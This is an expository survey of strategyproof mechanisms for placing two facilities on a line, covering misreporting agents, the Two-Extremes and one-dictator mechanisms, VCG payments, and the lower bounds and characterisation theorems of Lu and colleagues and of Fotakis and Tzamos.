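Suppose the planner fixes the groups before anyone reports, with agents 1, 2 and 3 in one group and agent 4 in the other, and places a facility at each group's median. In the example, agent 1 lives at -10 and agents 2 and 3 live at 0, so the median of her group is 0 whatever she reports. She cannot move the other facility either, so she gains nothing by lying. Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances*, observe that a lie can help an agent only if it changes the optimal grouping. Reporting -12 does this by moving the cut from just after the third agent to just after the first.

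If the planner fixes the groups in advance, agents gain nothing by lying, but the placement can be terrible. When agent 1 lives at 100 and the other three at 0, both medians are 0. Agent 1 walks 100, although facilities at 0 and 100 would spare everyone a walk. To avoid this, the planner has to let the reports influence the groups. Procaccia and Tennenholtz attribute the difficulty to this step, because no strategyproof method can determine from the agents' reports how the best placement divides them into left and right.

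An agent can still gain by lying when communities are far apart. Fotakis and Patsilinakos give a family of examples, one of which has three agents in a village at 0, 0.9 and 1 and five in another at 60, 60.1, 61, 61.1 and 62. The best placement is 0.9 and 61, so the agent at 60 walks 1. If she reports 3,600, the planner has to build there, because otherwise her report alone would add more than 3,500 to the total distance. The other facility then goes to 60.1, the median of the other seven agents, and the liar walks only 0.1. The three agents in the small village each walk about 60, and the true social cost rises from 4 to 182.3.

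Fotakis and Patsilinakos call this a singleton deviation, because the false report ends up in a group of its own. With the lie at -10, the agent brought a facility close to her home. Here, the agent sends one facility to a place where nobody lives, so the villages have to share the other and the median moves towards her.

Fotakis and Patsilinakos argue that, in practice, people mostly misreport within their own neighbourhood, because they know little about other neighbourhoods and because a distant false address is easy to detect from public information. This makes a report of 3,600 less of a worry. There is more reason to worry about someone who reports -12 instead of -10, because such a small lie would be hard to detect and still changes the groups.

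Perote-Pena and Perote (2003), in *The impossibility of strategy-proof clustering*, study methods that sort people into groups by similarity and then make one decision for each group from its members' reports. They prove that if people have single-peaked preferences over their own group's decision, no such method makes honesty the best choice in every case. This suggests that the incentive to lie comes from the grouping itself. The result does not settle the library problem, though, because people in the model depend on their own group's decision, whereas a resident can walk to the other group's library.

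### Preferences over pairs of sites

With two facilities, as Fotakis and Tzamos point out, preferences are no longer single-peaked.

One reason is that an agent judges a pair of sites by the nearer one alone, so she has no single favourite and likes every pair that includes her own position equally. Ehlers describes these ideal pairs, for an agent in the middle of the street, as two line segments in a plane with one axis for each facility. On a street from 0 to 10, an agent at 5 is equally happy with facilities at 0 and 5 or at 5 and 10. The pair halfway between these, 2.5 and 7.5, makes her walk 2.5. This could not happen with single-peaked preferences, under which an outcome between two others is never worse than both of them.

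No ordering of the pairs along a line restores the single peak, as the following example shows. It gives the individual costs of three agents, at 0, 10 and 20, under three pairs of sites.

| Facilities | Agent at 0 | Agent at 10 | Agent at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 and 21 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 20 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

An agent with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options on a line last. Each of these pairs is some agent's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle, and the agents' preferences over the pairs can't all be single-peaked.

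Majority voting also fails. With one facility, the median wins every head-to-head vote, but here no pair of locations does. Two of the three agents prefer 10 and 21 to 0 and 11, two prefer 1 and 20 to 10 and 21, and two prefer 0 and 11 to 1 and 20, so the votes form a cycle.

The argument for the median therefore no longer applies with two facilities, and strategyproof rules need a different justification. Some rules for two facilities may still give no one a reason to lie.

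### How payments would remove the problem

In the example with agents at -10, 0, 0 and 11, the second facility resembles an item at an auction. Having it at their own location is worth 10 to the agent at -10 and 11 to the agent at 11, because that is how far each would otherwise walk. Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that an auctioneer who gives an item for free to whoever claims to value it most invites everyone to exaggerate. The remedy is to charge a price that depends on the other bids.

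The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism sets such a price by charging each agent for the extra distance the others walk because she is there. If we count one unit of money as equal to one unit of distance, the agent at -10 faces the following choice.

| | She reports -10 | She reports -12 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 0 and 11 | -12 and 0 |
| Her own walk | 10 | 2 |
| The others' total walk | 0 | 11 |
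| The others' total walk without her | 0 | 0 |
| Her charge | 0 | 11 |
| Her walk plus her charge | 10 | 13 |

The lie still brings a facility close to her, but it takes one away from the agent at 11. Because she has to pay for that, she now does better by reporting her true location.

The charge also deters the lie in the two villages. If the agent at 60 reports 3,600, the other seven walk 182.2 in total instead of the 3 they would walk without her. She is charged the difference, 179.2, while the lie saves her 0.9.

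An honest agent may also have to pay. With honest reports, the agent at 11 gets a facility at her location, and the agent at -10 walks 10 as a result. Without the agent at 11, the facilities would go to -10 and 0 and nobody else would walk, so her charge is 10. Paying 10 is still better for her than walking 11, as she would without a facility nearby. The outcome is the same as in Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

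The planner cannot give the money to the agent at -10 as compensation. The charge equals the distance she reports, so she could report -10.9 and collect 10.9 instead of 10 without changing where the facilities go. The planner has to keep the money or spend it in a way that does not depend on the recipients' reports.

### Why some loss is unavoidable without payments

The lie at -10 proves that no strategyproof rule always finds the best placement for four agents. Each profile in the example has only one best placement, so a rule that always picks the best one must build at 0 and 11 in the first profile and at -12 and 0 in the second, and this rewards the lie.

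With three agents, a strategyproof mechanism can always achieve the best placement. The Two-Extremes mechanism is strategyproof, and under it only the middle agent has to travel, to the nearer of the other two. No placement gives a smaller total distance, because two of the three agents must share a facility, and their distances to it add up to at least the gap between them.

The example does not show how far above the optimum a strategyproof rule's social cost must be. A rule could build at 0 and 11 in both profiles and have a social cost of 12 in the second, where OPT is 11. Procaccia and Tennenholtz find a much larger gap with a different pair of profiles.

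Suppose one agent is at -1, one is at 1 and the remaining n - 2 are at 0. OPT is 1, because the best placement puts one facility at 0 and the other at either outlying agent, leaving the remaining agent to walk 1. Consider any deterministic strategyproof mechanism, and let δ = 2/(n - 2), which is small when there are many agents. If the mechanism puts no facility within δ of 0, the n - 2 agents there walk at least 2 in total, so its approximation ratio is at least 2. Otherwise, one facility is within δ of 0. By symmetry, we can assume the other is at 0 or to its left, so the agent at 1 walks at least 1 - δ.

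Suppose she reports 3/2. For the profile with agents at -1, 0 and 3/2, OPT is again 1, with facilities at 0 and 3/2. As before, the mechanism must put one facility within δ of 0 or have a ratio of at least 2. Strategyproofness restricts the other facility. It cannot be closer than 1 - δ to the point 1, or the agent who lives there would gain by reporting 3/2. This leaves two possibilities:

- The other facility is at δ or to the left of it. Then an agent who really lives at 3/2 walks at least 3/2 - δ.
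- The other facility is at 2 - δ or to the right of it. Then an agent at 3/2 walks at least 1/2 - δ. The agents at -1 and 0 have to use the facility near 0, and they walk at least 1 in total.

In both cases the social cost is at least 3/2 - δ, while OPT is 1. The approximation ratio is therefore at least

3/2 - 2/(n - 2).

This is 1.48 for 102 agents and approaches 3/2 as n grows. For six agents or fewer it is at most 1, so it gives no information.

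The false report is 3/2 because that value gives the strongest result. Ignoring δ, suppose the agent reports 1 + t, with t between 0 and 1. The mechanism can put the second facility at 2, the nearest allowed place to her reported position, which gives a social cost of 1 + (1 - t). Otherwise she has to use the facility at 0, and the best place for the second facility is -1, which gives a social cost of 1 + t. The smaller of these costs is largest when they are equal, at t = 1/2.

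The proof compares just two profiles, and the loss it establishes stays below half of OPT for any number of agents. Proofs that consider many profiles at once show that the loss grows with the number of agents.

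## Strategyproof rules for two facilities and what they cost

Strategyproof rules for two facilities are easy to find, but it is hard to find one that keeps the social cost within some multiple of OPT. For example, the planner can get a strategyproof rule by building at two fixed sites, or wherever two dictators say they live.

Another kind of rule uses everyone's report. The planner picks two numbers p and q in advance, sorts the reports from left to right, and builds at the p-th and q-th. Sui, Boutilier and Sandholm (2013), in *Analysis and Optimization of Multi-dimensional Percentile Mechanisms*, specify these rules by percentiles, so the planner doesn't need to know how many people will report. With nine people, their (0.25, 0.75) rule builds at the third and seventh reports. The fifths mechanism of Golomb and Tzamos is also one of these rules.

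### Building at the p-th and the q-th report

Percentile rules are strategyproof for the same reason the median is. By misreporting, an agent can only leave each of the p-th and q-th reports where it is or move it away from her, so her distance to the nearer facility cannot fall.

The lies in the previous section worked by changing how the planner divided the agents into two groups. A percentile rule places each facility at the report with a fixed rank in the full list, without dividing the agents.

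Percentile rules are not group strategyproof in the strong sense, although Sui and colleagues also claim that they are. Suppose nine agents are at 0, 1, 2, ..., 8, so that the (0.25, 0.75) rule builds at 2 and 6. If the agent at 5 reports 0 instead, the third-lowest report becomes 1 and the seventh-lowest is still 6. The agent at 1 then no longer has to walk, and the agent at 5 walks 1 as before. Percentile rules do satisfy the weak version, which rules out only joint lies from which every member gains.

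### Why nearly all of these rules have an unbounded ratio

A mechanism with a bounded ratio must achieve a social cost of zero whenever OPT is zero. This rules out every percentile rule except the one with p = 1 and q = n, which is the Two-Extremes mechanism. If p is at least 2, the rule fails when one agent is at 0 and all the others are at 1. Only the first report in the sorted list is 0, so the rule builds both facilities at 1 and the agent at 0 walks a distance of 1, although facilities at 0 and 1 would give a social cost of zero. If q is less than n, the rule fails in the same way with one agent at 1 and all the others at 0.

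In *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits*, Walsh (2020) uses profiles of this kind to prove the same result for the maximum cost. They work for both measures because the total and maximum costs are both zero if nobody has to walk.

Fixed sites fail when all the agents live at a spot that has no facility. Two dictators fail, for example, when both are at 0 and another agent is at 1. Fotakis and Tzamos call such mechanisms "socially intolerable".

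A rule can pass this test and still have an unbounded ratio. One rule on Walsh's list builds at the two leftmost distinct positions. It is strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto efficient, and when the agents stand at only two points it builds at both. But with agents at 0, 0.001 and 1, it builds at 0 and 0.001, and the agent at 1 walks 0.999. OPT is 0.001, so the ratio is 999, and it grows without limit as the middle agent moves toward 0.

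A rule with an unbounded ratio can still be useful. Sui and colleagues argue that the rule with the best worst-case guarantee may perform poorly in practice, and that a planner who has some idea of where people live should choose the percentiles accordingly. Suppose 100 residents live along a road in two villages, one between kilometres 0 and 1 and the other between kilometres 10 and 11, and are evenly spaced within each village. The table shows the approximate total distance they walk.

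| | 50 residents in each village | 80 in one, 20 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Best placement | 25 km | 25 km |
| 25th and 75th reports | 25 km | 200 km |
| Two-Extremes | 50 km | 50 km |

If the villages are equally large, the percentile rule puts a facility at the median of each, which is the best placement. If one village has 80 residents and the other has 20, it puts both facilities in the larger village, and the other 20 residents each travel nine or ten kilometres. Under Two-Extremes, the total travel distance is twice the optimum in both cases, because the rule builds at the outer edge of each village instead of in the middle. Two-Extremes is the safer choice for a planner who is unsure how large the villages are.

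### The Two-Extremes mechanism

Two-Extremes is group strategyproof even in the strong sense. If a group of agents lies and the leftmost report moves right as a result, the agent at the left end must be one of the liars. She had a facility at her location, and now both facilities are to her right, so she is worse off. The same argument applies at the right end. If neither facility moves inward, nobody gets a closer facility, because everyone lives between the two original sites.

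Two-Extremes has an approximation ratio of n − 2. To see why the ratio cannot be larger, divide the agents into those who use the left facility in the best placement and those who use the right one. The leftmost agent is in the left group. Suppose another member of that group lives at a distance d from her. In the best placement, their distances to the facility they share add up to at least d, so OPT is at least d. Two-Extremes places a facility at the leftmost agent's position, so the other agent walks at most d, and therefore at most OPT. The same reasoning covers the right group. The two end agents do not walk at all, so the total distance is at most (n − 2) · OPT.

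Bounding the cost of each of n − 2 agents by OPT gives a total bound that is exact on some profiles. One example has 12 agents, with one at 0, ten at 0.01 and one at 1.

- Two-Extremes builds at 0 and 1. The ten agents walk 0.01 each, and the social cost is 0.10.
- The best placement is 0.01 and 1. Only the agent at 0 has to walk, and the social cost is 0.01.

The ratio is 10, which is n − 2, and it would still be 10 if the ten agents stood together anywhere else between 0 and 1. An example is a village with one isolated house on either side. Two-Extremes puts a library at each isolated house and none in the village, and the ratio grows with the village's population.

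Procaccia and Tennenholtz give this ratio as n − 1 in the journal version of their paper (December 2013), and Sui and colleagues repeat it. Lu and colleagues, as well as Fotakis and Tzamos, credit Procaccia and Tennenholtz with n − 2. Both figures are correct upper bounds, but n − 2 is the exact ratio, because the profile with 12 agents attains it. The bound can be lowered to n − 2 because neither of the two end agents has to walk.

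The ratio can be larger if the planner gives some agents more weight than others. *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026) gives it as 1 + (n − 2) · w_max / w_min, where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights. Suppose two people live alone at 0 and 1, and a family of ten lives at 0.01 and reports as a single agent with weight 10. Two-Extremes would be optimal if the three agents had equal weight. Here it makes all ten family members walk 0.01, when a facility at 0.01 would make only the person at 0 walk that far. The total distance is again ten times OPT.

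### A mechanism with one dictator

Two-Extremes does not apply to agents who live around a circle, because a circle has no leftmost or rightmost agent. Lu and colleagues designed a very different mechanism for this case, and Fotakis and Tzamos adapted it to the line.

The first facility always goes to the dictator's report. Measure positions from there, so that she is at 0, and let d_L and d_R be her distances to the leftmost and the rightmost agent. The second facility goes to the side on which the agents extend farther:

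if d_L ≤ d_R, it goes to max(d_R, 2d_L)

if d_L > d_R, it goes to −max(d_L, 2d_R)

Suppose the ends are at −3 and 4. The right end is farther away, but the second facility goes to 6, where nobody lives, because twice 3 is more than 4. The agent at 4 has to walk 2, and putting the facility at 4 instead would have spared her the walk without making anyone else worse off.

If a report of 4 brought a facility to 4, however, an agent who lives a little closer to the dictator would have a reason to lie. Suppose the agent on the right lives at 2.9. The left end is then farther from the dictator, so the second facility goes to the left, and she walks 2.9 to the dictator's facility. By reporting 4 she would get a facility 1.1 away. If a report of 4 brings the facility only to 6, it is 3.1 away from her, and the lie does not help. An agent at 2.99 would lie for any site short of 5.98, and the same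 reasoning applies to agents up to 3. So 6 is the nearest site that gives none of them a reason to lie.

The following table shows where the second facility goes as the right end varies, with the left end fixed at −3.

| Position of the right end | Second facility | Distance the agent there walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 2.9 | −5.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

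The right-end agent's option set on her side of the dictator consists of 0 and every point from 6 outwards. An agent at 4 can get a facility at 0 or at 6 but nowhere in between, and 6 is nearer.

The agent at −3 cannot gain either. To bring the second facility to her side, she has to claim to live beyond −4. The second facility then goes to −8 or farther, since it must be at least twice as far from the dictator as the right end is, and the dictator's facility is still nearer to her. More generally, a lie that switches the side puts the second facility at least twice as far from the dictator as the liar really is, so it is no closer to her than the dictator's facility.

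Once the dictator has reported, the others can move only one of the two facilities. Qin and colleagues study the same situation, except that the first facility already exists. Their mechanism for the maximum cost also starts by comparing the distances from that facility to the two ends.

Lu and colleagues prove that the circle mechanism is group strategyproof in the weak sense, and the version on the line has the same property. The line version is not group strategyproof in the strong sense. In the example, the agent at −3 can report −2, which moves the second facility from 6 to 4. The agent at 4 then no longer has to walk, and the agent at −3 walks 3 either way.

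### Why one dictator costs at most n − 1 times OPT

The dictator does not walk, and each of the other n − 1 agents walks at most OPT. Lu, Luo and Zhang (2024) give the proof in *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*, improving on an earlier bound of 2n − 1. As before, the best placement divides the agents into two groups, and two agents in the same group are at most OPT apart. We can assume the dictator is in the left group, since the other case is the mirror image.

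- Everyone else in the left group can use the dictator's facility, which is at most OPT away.
- If the second facility goes to the left, the right end is closer to the dictator than the left end is. The left end is in her group, so it is at most OPT away, and everyone in the right group is therefore within OPT of her too.
- If the second facility goes exactly to the right end, the right group has a facility at the position of one of its own members, and nobody in the group is more than OPT from it.
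- If the second facility goes to 2d_L, everyone in the right group lives between the two facilities. These are 2d_L apart, so the nearer one is at most d_L away, and d_L is at most OPT.

The mechanism attains this ratio when the leftmost and rightmost agents are equally far from the dictator. Suppose the dictator is at 0, one agent is at −1 and ten agents are at 1. The mechanism puts the second facility at 2, so the other eleven agents each travel a distance of 1 and the social cost is 11. With facilities at 0 and 1, only the agent at −1 would travel, so OPT is 1.

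### Choosing between the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms do badly on different profiles, as the two examples with 12 agents show.

| Profile | OPT | Two-Extremes | One dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at 0, ten at 0.01, one at 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 if the dictator is one of the ten, otherwise 0.10 |
| One agent at −1, the dictator at 0, ten agents at 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

A planner who knows roughly where people live can use this difference. If most of them live in a village between two isolated houses, one much farther away than the other, she can name a villager as dictator, which puts one library in the village and the other at the more distant house. In the earlier example with two equal villages, the one-dictator mechanism has a cost of between about 37 and 50 kilometres, depending on where in her village the dictator lives, compared with 50 for Two-Extremes.

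On some profiles the choice between the two mechanisms makes no difference. Put one agent at −1, 50 agents at 0 and 49 at 1. Facilities at 0 and 1 give a social cost of 1, but Two-Extremes builds at −1 and 1, so the 50 agents at 0 each walk 1 and the social cost is 50. A dictator at −1 or 1 leads to the same two locations. If the dictator is at 0, the second facility goes to 2, and the 49 agents at 1 and the one at −1 each walk 1, which again gives a social cost of 50. No deterministic strategyproof mechanism does much better than these two in the worst case.

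The four cases above also show that the one-dictator mechanism has a ratio of 2 for the maximum cost (the longest walk), the same as Two-Extremes. For any division of the agents into a left and a right group, nobody walks farther than the length of the longer group, and with the best division the optimum is half that length.

The two rules differ more in how they treat people. Two-Extremes is anonymous, but it always favours the two agents who live farthest out. Anyone who falsely claims such a position only moves a facility to a place where she does not live. The dictatorial rule favours the same agent wherever she lives. A planner could choose the dictator by lot before anyone reports, which would give everybody the same chance, but the second facility may still be wasted on a point where nobody lives. Two-Extremes is always Pareto efficient. Fotakis and Tzamos proved that with five or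 more agents, every other deterministic strategyproof mechanism with a bounded ratio has a dictator, so Two-Extremes is the only anonymous one.

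## Why the loss grows with the number of agents

In 2010, Lu and colleagues proved that every deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a ratio of at least (n − 1)/2. With 101 agents, every such mechanism has a social cost of at least 50 times OPT on some profile, or comes arbitrarily close to that. The earlier lower bound was about 3/2, and *Tighter Bounds for Facility Games* (Lu, Wang and Zhou, 2009) raised it to 2 − 4/(n − 2), which is below 2 for any number of agents. Those bounds left open whether a deterministic rule could do much better than Two-Extremes, which has a ratio of n − 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, who had conjectured a bound that grows in proportion to n, conclude that no nontrivial deterministic mechanism exists for the social cost.

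The earlier proofs could not show more than a constant loss because they follow a single liar. Strategyproofness restricts the outcome after a lie only by requiring that the liar end up no closer to a facility, and one person's distance adds little to the total. A large loss requires many people to walk too far, so the proof needs a condition that applies to groups. Group strategyproofness would be enough, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz had already noted that it forces a loss proportional to n, but some strategyproof mechanisms are not group strategyproof. Lu and colleagues found a weaker condition that every strategyproof mechanism satisfies.

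### Joint lies from a single address

A mechanism is partial group strategyproof if no set of agents standing at the same point can gain by misreporting together. The agents may report different false positions. Write S for the set, x for the point where its members live, x′ₛ for their false reports and x₋ₛ for everyone else's reports. The condition is

cost( f(x, …, x, x₋ₛ), x ) ≤ cost( f(x′ₛ, x₋ₛ), x ).

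Because the members share an address, they all walk the same distance, and a lie that helps one of them helps them all.

Every strategyproof mechanism has this property. Suppose three agents live at 4 and consider reporting 6, 1 and 9. We can compare this with truthful reporting by changing their reports to 4 one at a time, keeping all other reports fixed at each step.

| | Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Agent 3 reports |
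|---|---|---|---|
| All three lie | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent 1 tells the truth | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent 2 does too | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| All three are honest | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only agent 1's report changes between the first row and the second. She lives at 4, so strategyproofness guarantees that she walks no farther in the second row than in the first. The other two agents lie in both rows, but the guarantee holds whatever they report. The same reasoning applies to agent 2 in the next step and to agent 3 in the last. The distance from 4 to the nearest facility therefore never increases from one row to the next, so the neighbours do at least as well in the last row as in the first. The same argument works for a larger group, with more rows in the table.

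Each step of the proof compares distances from the home of the agent who changes her report, so the steps can be combined only if all these agents live at the same point.

It follows that whenever a crowd can gain by lying together, one of its members can gain by lying alone, for some combination of reports by the others. For example, a crowd can gain by lying together under the rule that always minimises the total walking distance. Suppose 50 people live at 0, another 50 live in a block of flats at 19 metres, and one person lives at 1,000 metres. The planner builds at 0 and 1,000, for a total of 950 metres, because building at 0 and 19 would give a total of 981. If everyone in the flats reports 21, building at 0 and 1,000 appears to give a total of 1,050 metres, while building at 0 and 21 appears to give 979. The planner therefore builds at 0 and 21, and each person in the flats walks 2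 metres instead of 19.

Now suppose they switch to 21 one by one. The first 32 lies don't move either facility. With the 33rd, the reported total for facilities at 0 and 1,000 rises to 1,016 metres, while the total for 0 and 21 falls to 1,013. The 33rd liar therefore moves a facility from 1,000 to 21 by herself and cuts her walk from 19 metres to 2.

Golomb and Tzamos also use the lemma to turn a strategyproof mechanism for 2n agents into one for n agents by entering every report twice. A lie by one agent becomes a joint lie by two agents at the same point, so by the lemma the new mechanism is strategyproof. *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (2025) extends the lemma to agents who want a facility at a certain distance from home, provided that the members of the group also want the same distance.

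### The sites a crowd can bring about

With two facilities, an agent's option set contains every position where she can get a facility by changing her own report while the other reports stay fixed. Under Two-Extremes, if the other agents are at 0 and 10, she can get a facility at 0 or anywhere to its left, and at 10 or anywhere to its right, but nowhere in between. Fotakis and Tzamos call such a gap in the option set a hole.

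A strategyproof mechanism always places a facility at the point in an agent's option set nearest to her true position. Otherwise, she could gain by misreporting her position to bring a facility to that point.

- If a facility stands at z and an agent changes her report to z, a facility remains at z. The point z is in her option set, and for an agent who lives at z it is the nearest point possible.
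- The ends of a gap belong to the option set. If the set contains points as close as you like to some position, an agent who lives there must have a cost of zero, so there is a facility at that position.

The option set of a crowd at one address is defined in the same way, as every position its members can bring about with some combination of reports. By the same argument, with partial group strategyproofness in place of strategyproofness, the crowd always gets the nearest point of its option set.

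Lu and colleagues call this the image set, and Barberà and Peleg had used a similar idea in a 1990 paper on voting. The set describes the outcomes of infinitely many profiles at once.

### Two crowds and a lone agent

Suppose the number of agents, n, is odd. A left crowd of (n − 1)/2 agents is at a, a right crowd of the same size is at b, and the last agent is at 1, with a ≤ b ≤ 1. The rest of the proof uses n = 101, so each crowd has 50 agents.

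If the crowds are far apart, the best placement gives each its own facility, and the lone agent has to walk. If they are close together, they share one facility and the other goes to the lone agent. The best placement switches when the crowds' total walk if they share, 50 · (b − a), equals the lone agent's walk if they don't, 1 − b.

The proof shows that a strategyproof mechanism with a ratio below 50 cannot make this change and must build facilities at both a and b whenever a < b < 1.

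The first claim is that, with the right crowd fixed at b and the lone agent at 1, the left crowd's option set contains every point to the left of b. Suppose it lacks some such point c.

1. The option set has points on both sides of c. If the left crowd reports b, all agents stand at b or 1, OPT is zero, and the mechanism must build at b. If the left crowd reports a point very far to the left, OPT is at most 1 − b, because facilities there and at b leave only the lone agent to walk. A ratio below 50 then keeps the social cost below 50 · (1 − b), so the crowd of 50 must have a facility less than 1 − b away. If the crowd is far enough out, that facility lies to the left of c.
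2. So c lies in a gap. Call its left end l. Its right end is at b or to the left of b.
3. Let the left crowd live at l + ε, just inside the gap, where ε is less than half the gap's width. The nearest point of its option set is l, so the mechanism builds at l.
4. Now move the lone agent from 1 to l. There is already a facility at l, so by the first of the two facts one remains there.
5. The profile now has 50 agents at l + ε, 50 at b and one at l. With facilities at l + ε and b, only the agent at l would walk, so OPT is ε. The mechanism, however, has a facility at l and only one other to place. Pair each member of the left crowd with a member of the right crowd. In each pair, either the left member uses the facility at l and walks ε, or she uses the other facility. In that case the two members of the pair together walk at least the distance between the crowds, which is more than ε. The 50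 pairs walk at least 50ε in total, which is 50 times OPT.

This contradicts the assumption that the ratio is below 50, so the gap cannot exist. The left crowd can have a facility at any point to the left of b, and when the crowd lives at a, the mechanism places a facility at a.

The one-dictator mechanism has such a gap, so it illustrates steps 3 to 5. Suppose the dictator is in the right crowd, at 0, and the lone agent is at 1. The second facility goes to the left only if the left crowd is more than 1 away, and then to −2 or farther left. The left crowd's option set therefore has a gap from −2 to 0. Suppose the left crowd is at −1.9, inside this gap.

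| Position of the lone agent | Facilities | Social cost | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 and 0 | 6 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 and 0 | 5 | 0.1 |

Each person in the left crowd walks 0.1 in both rows. In the first row, this wastes little, because the lone agent has to walk in the best placement too. In the second row, the facility at −2 suits only one agent, and her 50 neighbours walk to it.

The argument for the right crowd is the mirror image, except that no agent has to move far away. With the left crowd at a and the lone agent at 1, the mechanism must build at a if the right crowd reports a, and at 1 if it reports 1, because OPT is zero in both cases. The right crowd's option set therefore contains a and 1, so any point missing between them would lie in a gap whose ends are in [a, 1]. Suppose the right crowd is ε to the left of the gap's right end. The mechanism builds at that end, and it still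 does so after the lone agent moves there. The 50 pairs again walk at least 50ε in total, while OPT is ε. So the right crowd's option set has no gap between a and 1 either, and the mechanism builds at b.

### Two facilities ten centimetres apart

A mechanism with a ratio below 50 has now assigned both facilities to the crowds, even if the crowds are almost at the same point. Lu and colleagues choose a = 0 and b = 1/n². With 101 agents on a street one kilometre long, b is 1/10,201 of a kilometre, or about 10 centimetres.

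- The mechanism builds one library at 0 and the other 10 centimetres away. The lone agent walks the whole kilometre, less those 10 centimetres.
- The best placement puts one library at either crowd and the other at the lone agent. Fifty people walk 10 centimetres each, about 4.9 metres in total.

The ratio is 204, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism keeps it below 50. So no such mechanism exists, which proves the bound. For general n, the ratio on this profile is 2(n + 1), well above the (n − 1)/2 needed for the contradiction.

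The choice of 1/n² is only for convenience. As the crowds get closer together, the total walk in the best placement shrinks toward zero while the lone agent still walks almost a kilometre, so the ratio grows without limit. A mechanism whose option sets have none of these gaps is therefore much worse than 50 times OPT.

### Why a crowd has to lose

A planner who wants a low social cost has to build a library for each of two crowds that are far apart, but only one for a single crowd that is slightly spread out. But the planner learns how far apart people are only from what they report. If the planner builds a second library when the crowds are 21 metres apart but not when they are 19 metres apart, people 19 metres from the other crowd have a reason to say they are 21 metres from it.

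One way to remove this temptation is to build a library wherever each crowd says it is. Neither crowd then has a reason to lie, but the lone agent gets no library, even when the crowds are 10 centimetres apart. The alternative is to rule out some stretch of the street as a site for the crowd's library, so that someone who lives there cannot get a library near her by exaggerating. A crowd that lives just inside that stretch then has to walk to its edge, even if only one person lives at the edge.

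Two-Extremes puts the two facilities at the locations of the leftmost and rightmost agents. If one crowd is at 0, a second crowd of 50 is at 0.9, and a lone agent is at 1, the facilities go at 0 and 1, and all 50 members of the second crowd have to travel to the one at 1.

The crowds have equal sizes because the proof does not establish which of them is next to a gap. The mechanism's ratio is at least the size of the crowd next to the gap, so the proof guarantees only the size of the smaller crowd as a bound, which is largest when the crowds are equal. With an even number of agents, one crowd has an extra member, and the same argument gives a bound of (n − 2)/2.

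For a particular mechanism, the gaps are known, so the profile can be more lopsided. Two-Extremes, for example, reaches its ratio of n − 2 on the village between two isolated houses. With 101 agents that ratio is 99, about twice the lower bound of 50. Fotakis and Tzamos later raised the lower bound to n − 2, which matches the ratio of Two-Extremes.

### Streets that end

The first step for the left crowd moves 50 people very far to the left. This may seem to work only on an infinite line, since on a real street the planner could reject a report from beyond the last house.

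But the crowd's reports can stay close to 0. The final profile requires only that the left crowd can get a facility at 0, so it is enough to rule out a gap around 0. Suppose the crowd reports −1. As before, OPT is at most 1 − b, and a ratio below 50 forces the mechanism to build less than 1 − b away from −1. That site is between −2 and 0, so the left end of any gap around 0 is also to the right of −2. Every position in the proof therefore fits on a street from −2 to 1.

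The length of that street does not matter either, because the ratio stays the same when all distances change by the same factor. On a 300-metre street, for example, the two crowds live about 200 metres from the left end and the lone agent lives at the right end. The bound of (n − 1)/2 therefore holds on any bounded interval. Lu and colleagues state that it also holds in any space that looks like a line close up, such as a circle.

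## Which deterministic mechanisms are possible

The bound of (n − 1)/2 applies to every deterministic strategyproof mechanism, but it doesn't characterize these mechanisms. Economists had instead listed properties that a good rule should have and looked for all the rules that have them, as Moulin did for one facility. For two facilities, natural properties to require are strategyproofness, Pareto efficiency and continuity. A rule is continuous if a small change in the reports moves the facilities only a small distance.

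### The economists' answer

Many rules are possible if continuity is not required. Sonoda, Todo and Yokoo show in *False-Name-Proof Locations of Two Facilities* that for any profile and any two different reported positions, some strategyproof and Pareto-efficient rule builds at exactly those two. One such rule builds at the two leftmost distinct positions. This rule is discontinuous, since if the agents are at 0, 0 and 10 and the second one moves to 0.01, a facility jumps from 10 to 0.01.

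Miyagawa's 1998 dissertation characterised Two-Extremes, which economists call the extreme-peaks rule. Heo later derived it from a larger family of rules that satisfy continuity, anonymity, strategyproofness and a condition called users only. This last condition roughly requires each facility's position to depend only on the agents who use it. The rules in this family place each facility at a generalised median, with a separate set of n + 1 phantoms for each facility. Two-Extremes is the only one of these rules that is also efficient. Heo notes that Miyagawa had characterised it without the users-only condition.

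Requiring a bounded approximation ratio also rules out every member of Heo's family except Two-Extremes, because only Two-Extremes always builds at both locations when the agents occupy exactly two.

Requiring solidarity leads to other rules. Solidarity means that when one agent's preferences change, the others all gain or all lose, with indifference allowed. Ehlers restates a theorem that Miyagawa published in 2001: with four or more agents, the only efficient rules that satisfy solidarity are the one that builds at the two leftmost distinct positions and its mirror image. Two-Extremes doesn't satisfy it. Suppose the agents are at 0, 4, 6 and 10, and the agent at 0 moves to 20. The facilities move from 0 and 10 to 4 and 20, which helps the agent at 4 and hurts the agent at 10.

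### The theorem of Fotakis and Tzamos

Fotakis and Tzamos also looked for all the rules with certain properties, but they dropped efficiency, anonymity and continuity and asked only for a bounded approximation ratio. They call a deterministic strategyproof mechanism nice if its ratio is bounded. Their theorem is:

With five or more agents, every nice mechanism for two facilities on a line either is Two-Extremes or has a unique dictator.

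The theorem also applies when the planner wants to minimize the longest walk instead of the total. The maximum cost is always between 1/n of the social cost and the full social cost, so a mechanism with a bounded ratio for one has a bounded ratio for the other.

An anonymous mechanism cannot have a dictator, so Two-Extremes is the only anonymous nice mechanism for two facilities. With one facility, by contrast, a planner who wants an anonymous mechanism can choose among Moulin's medians.

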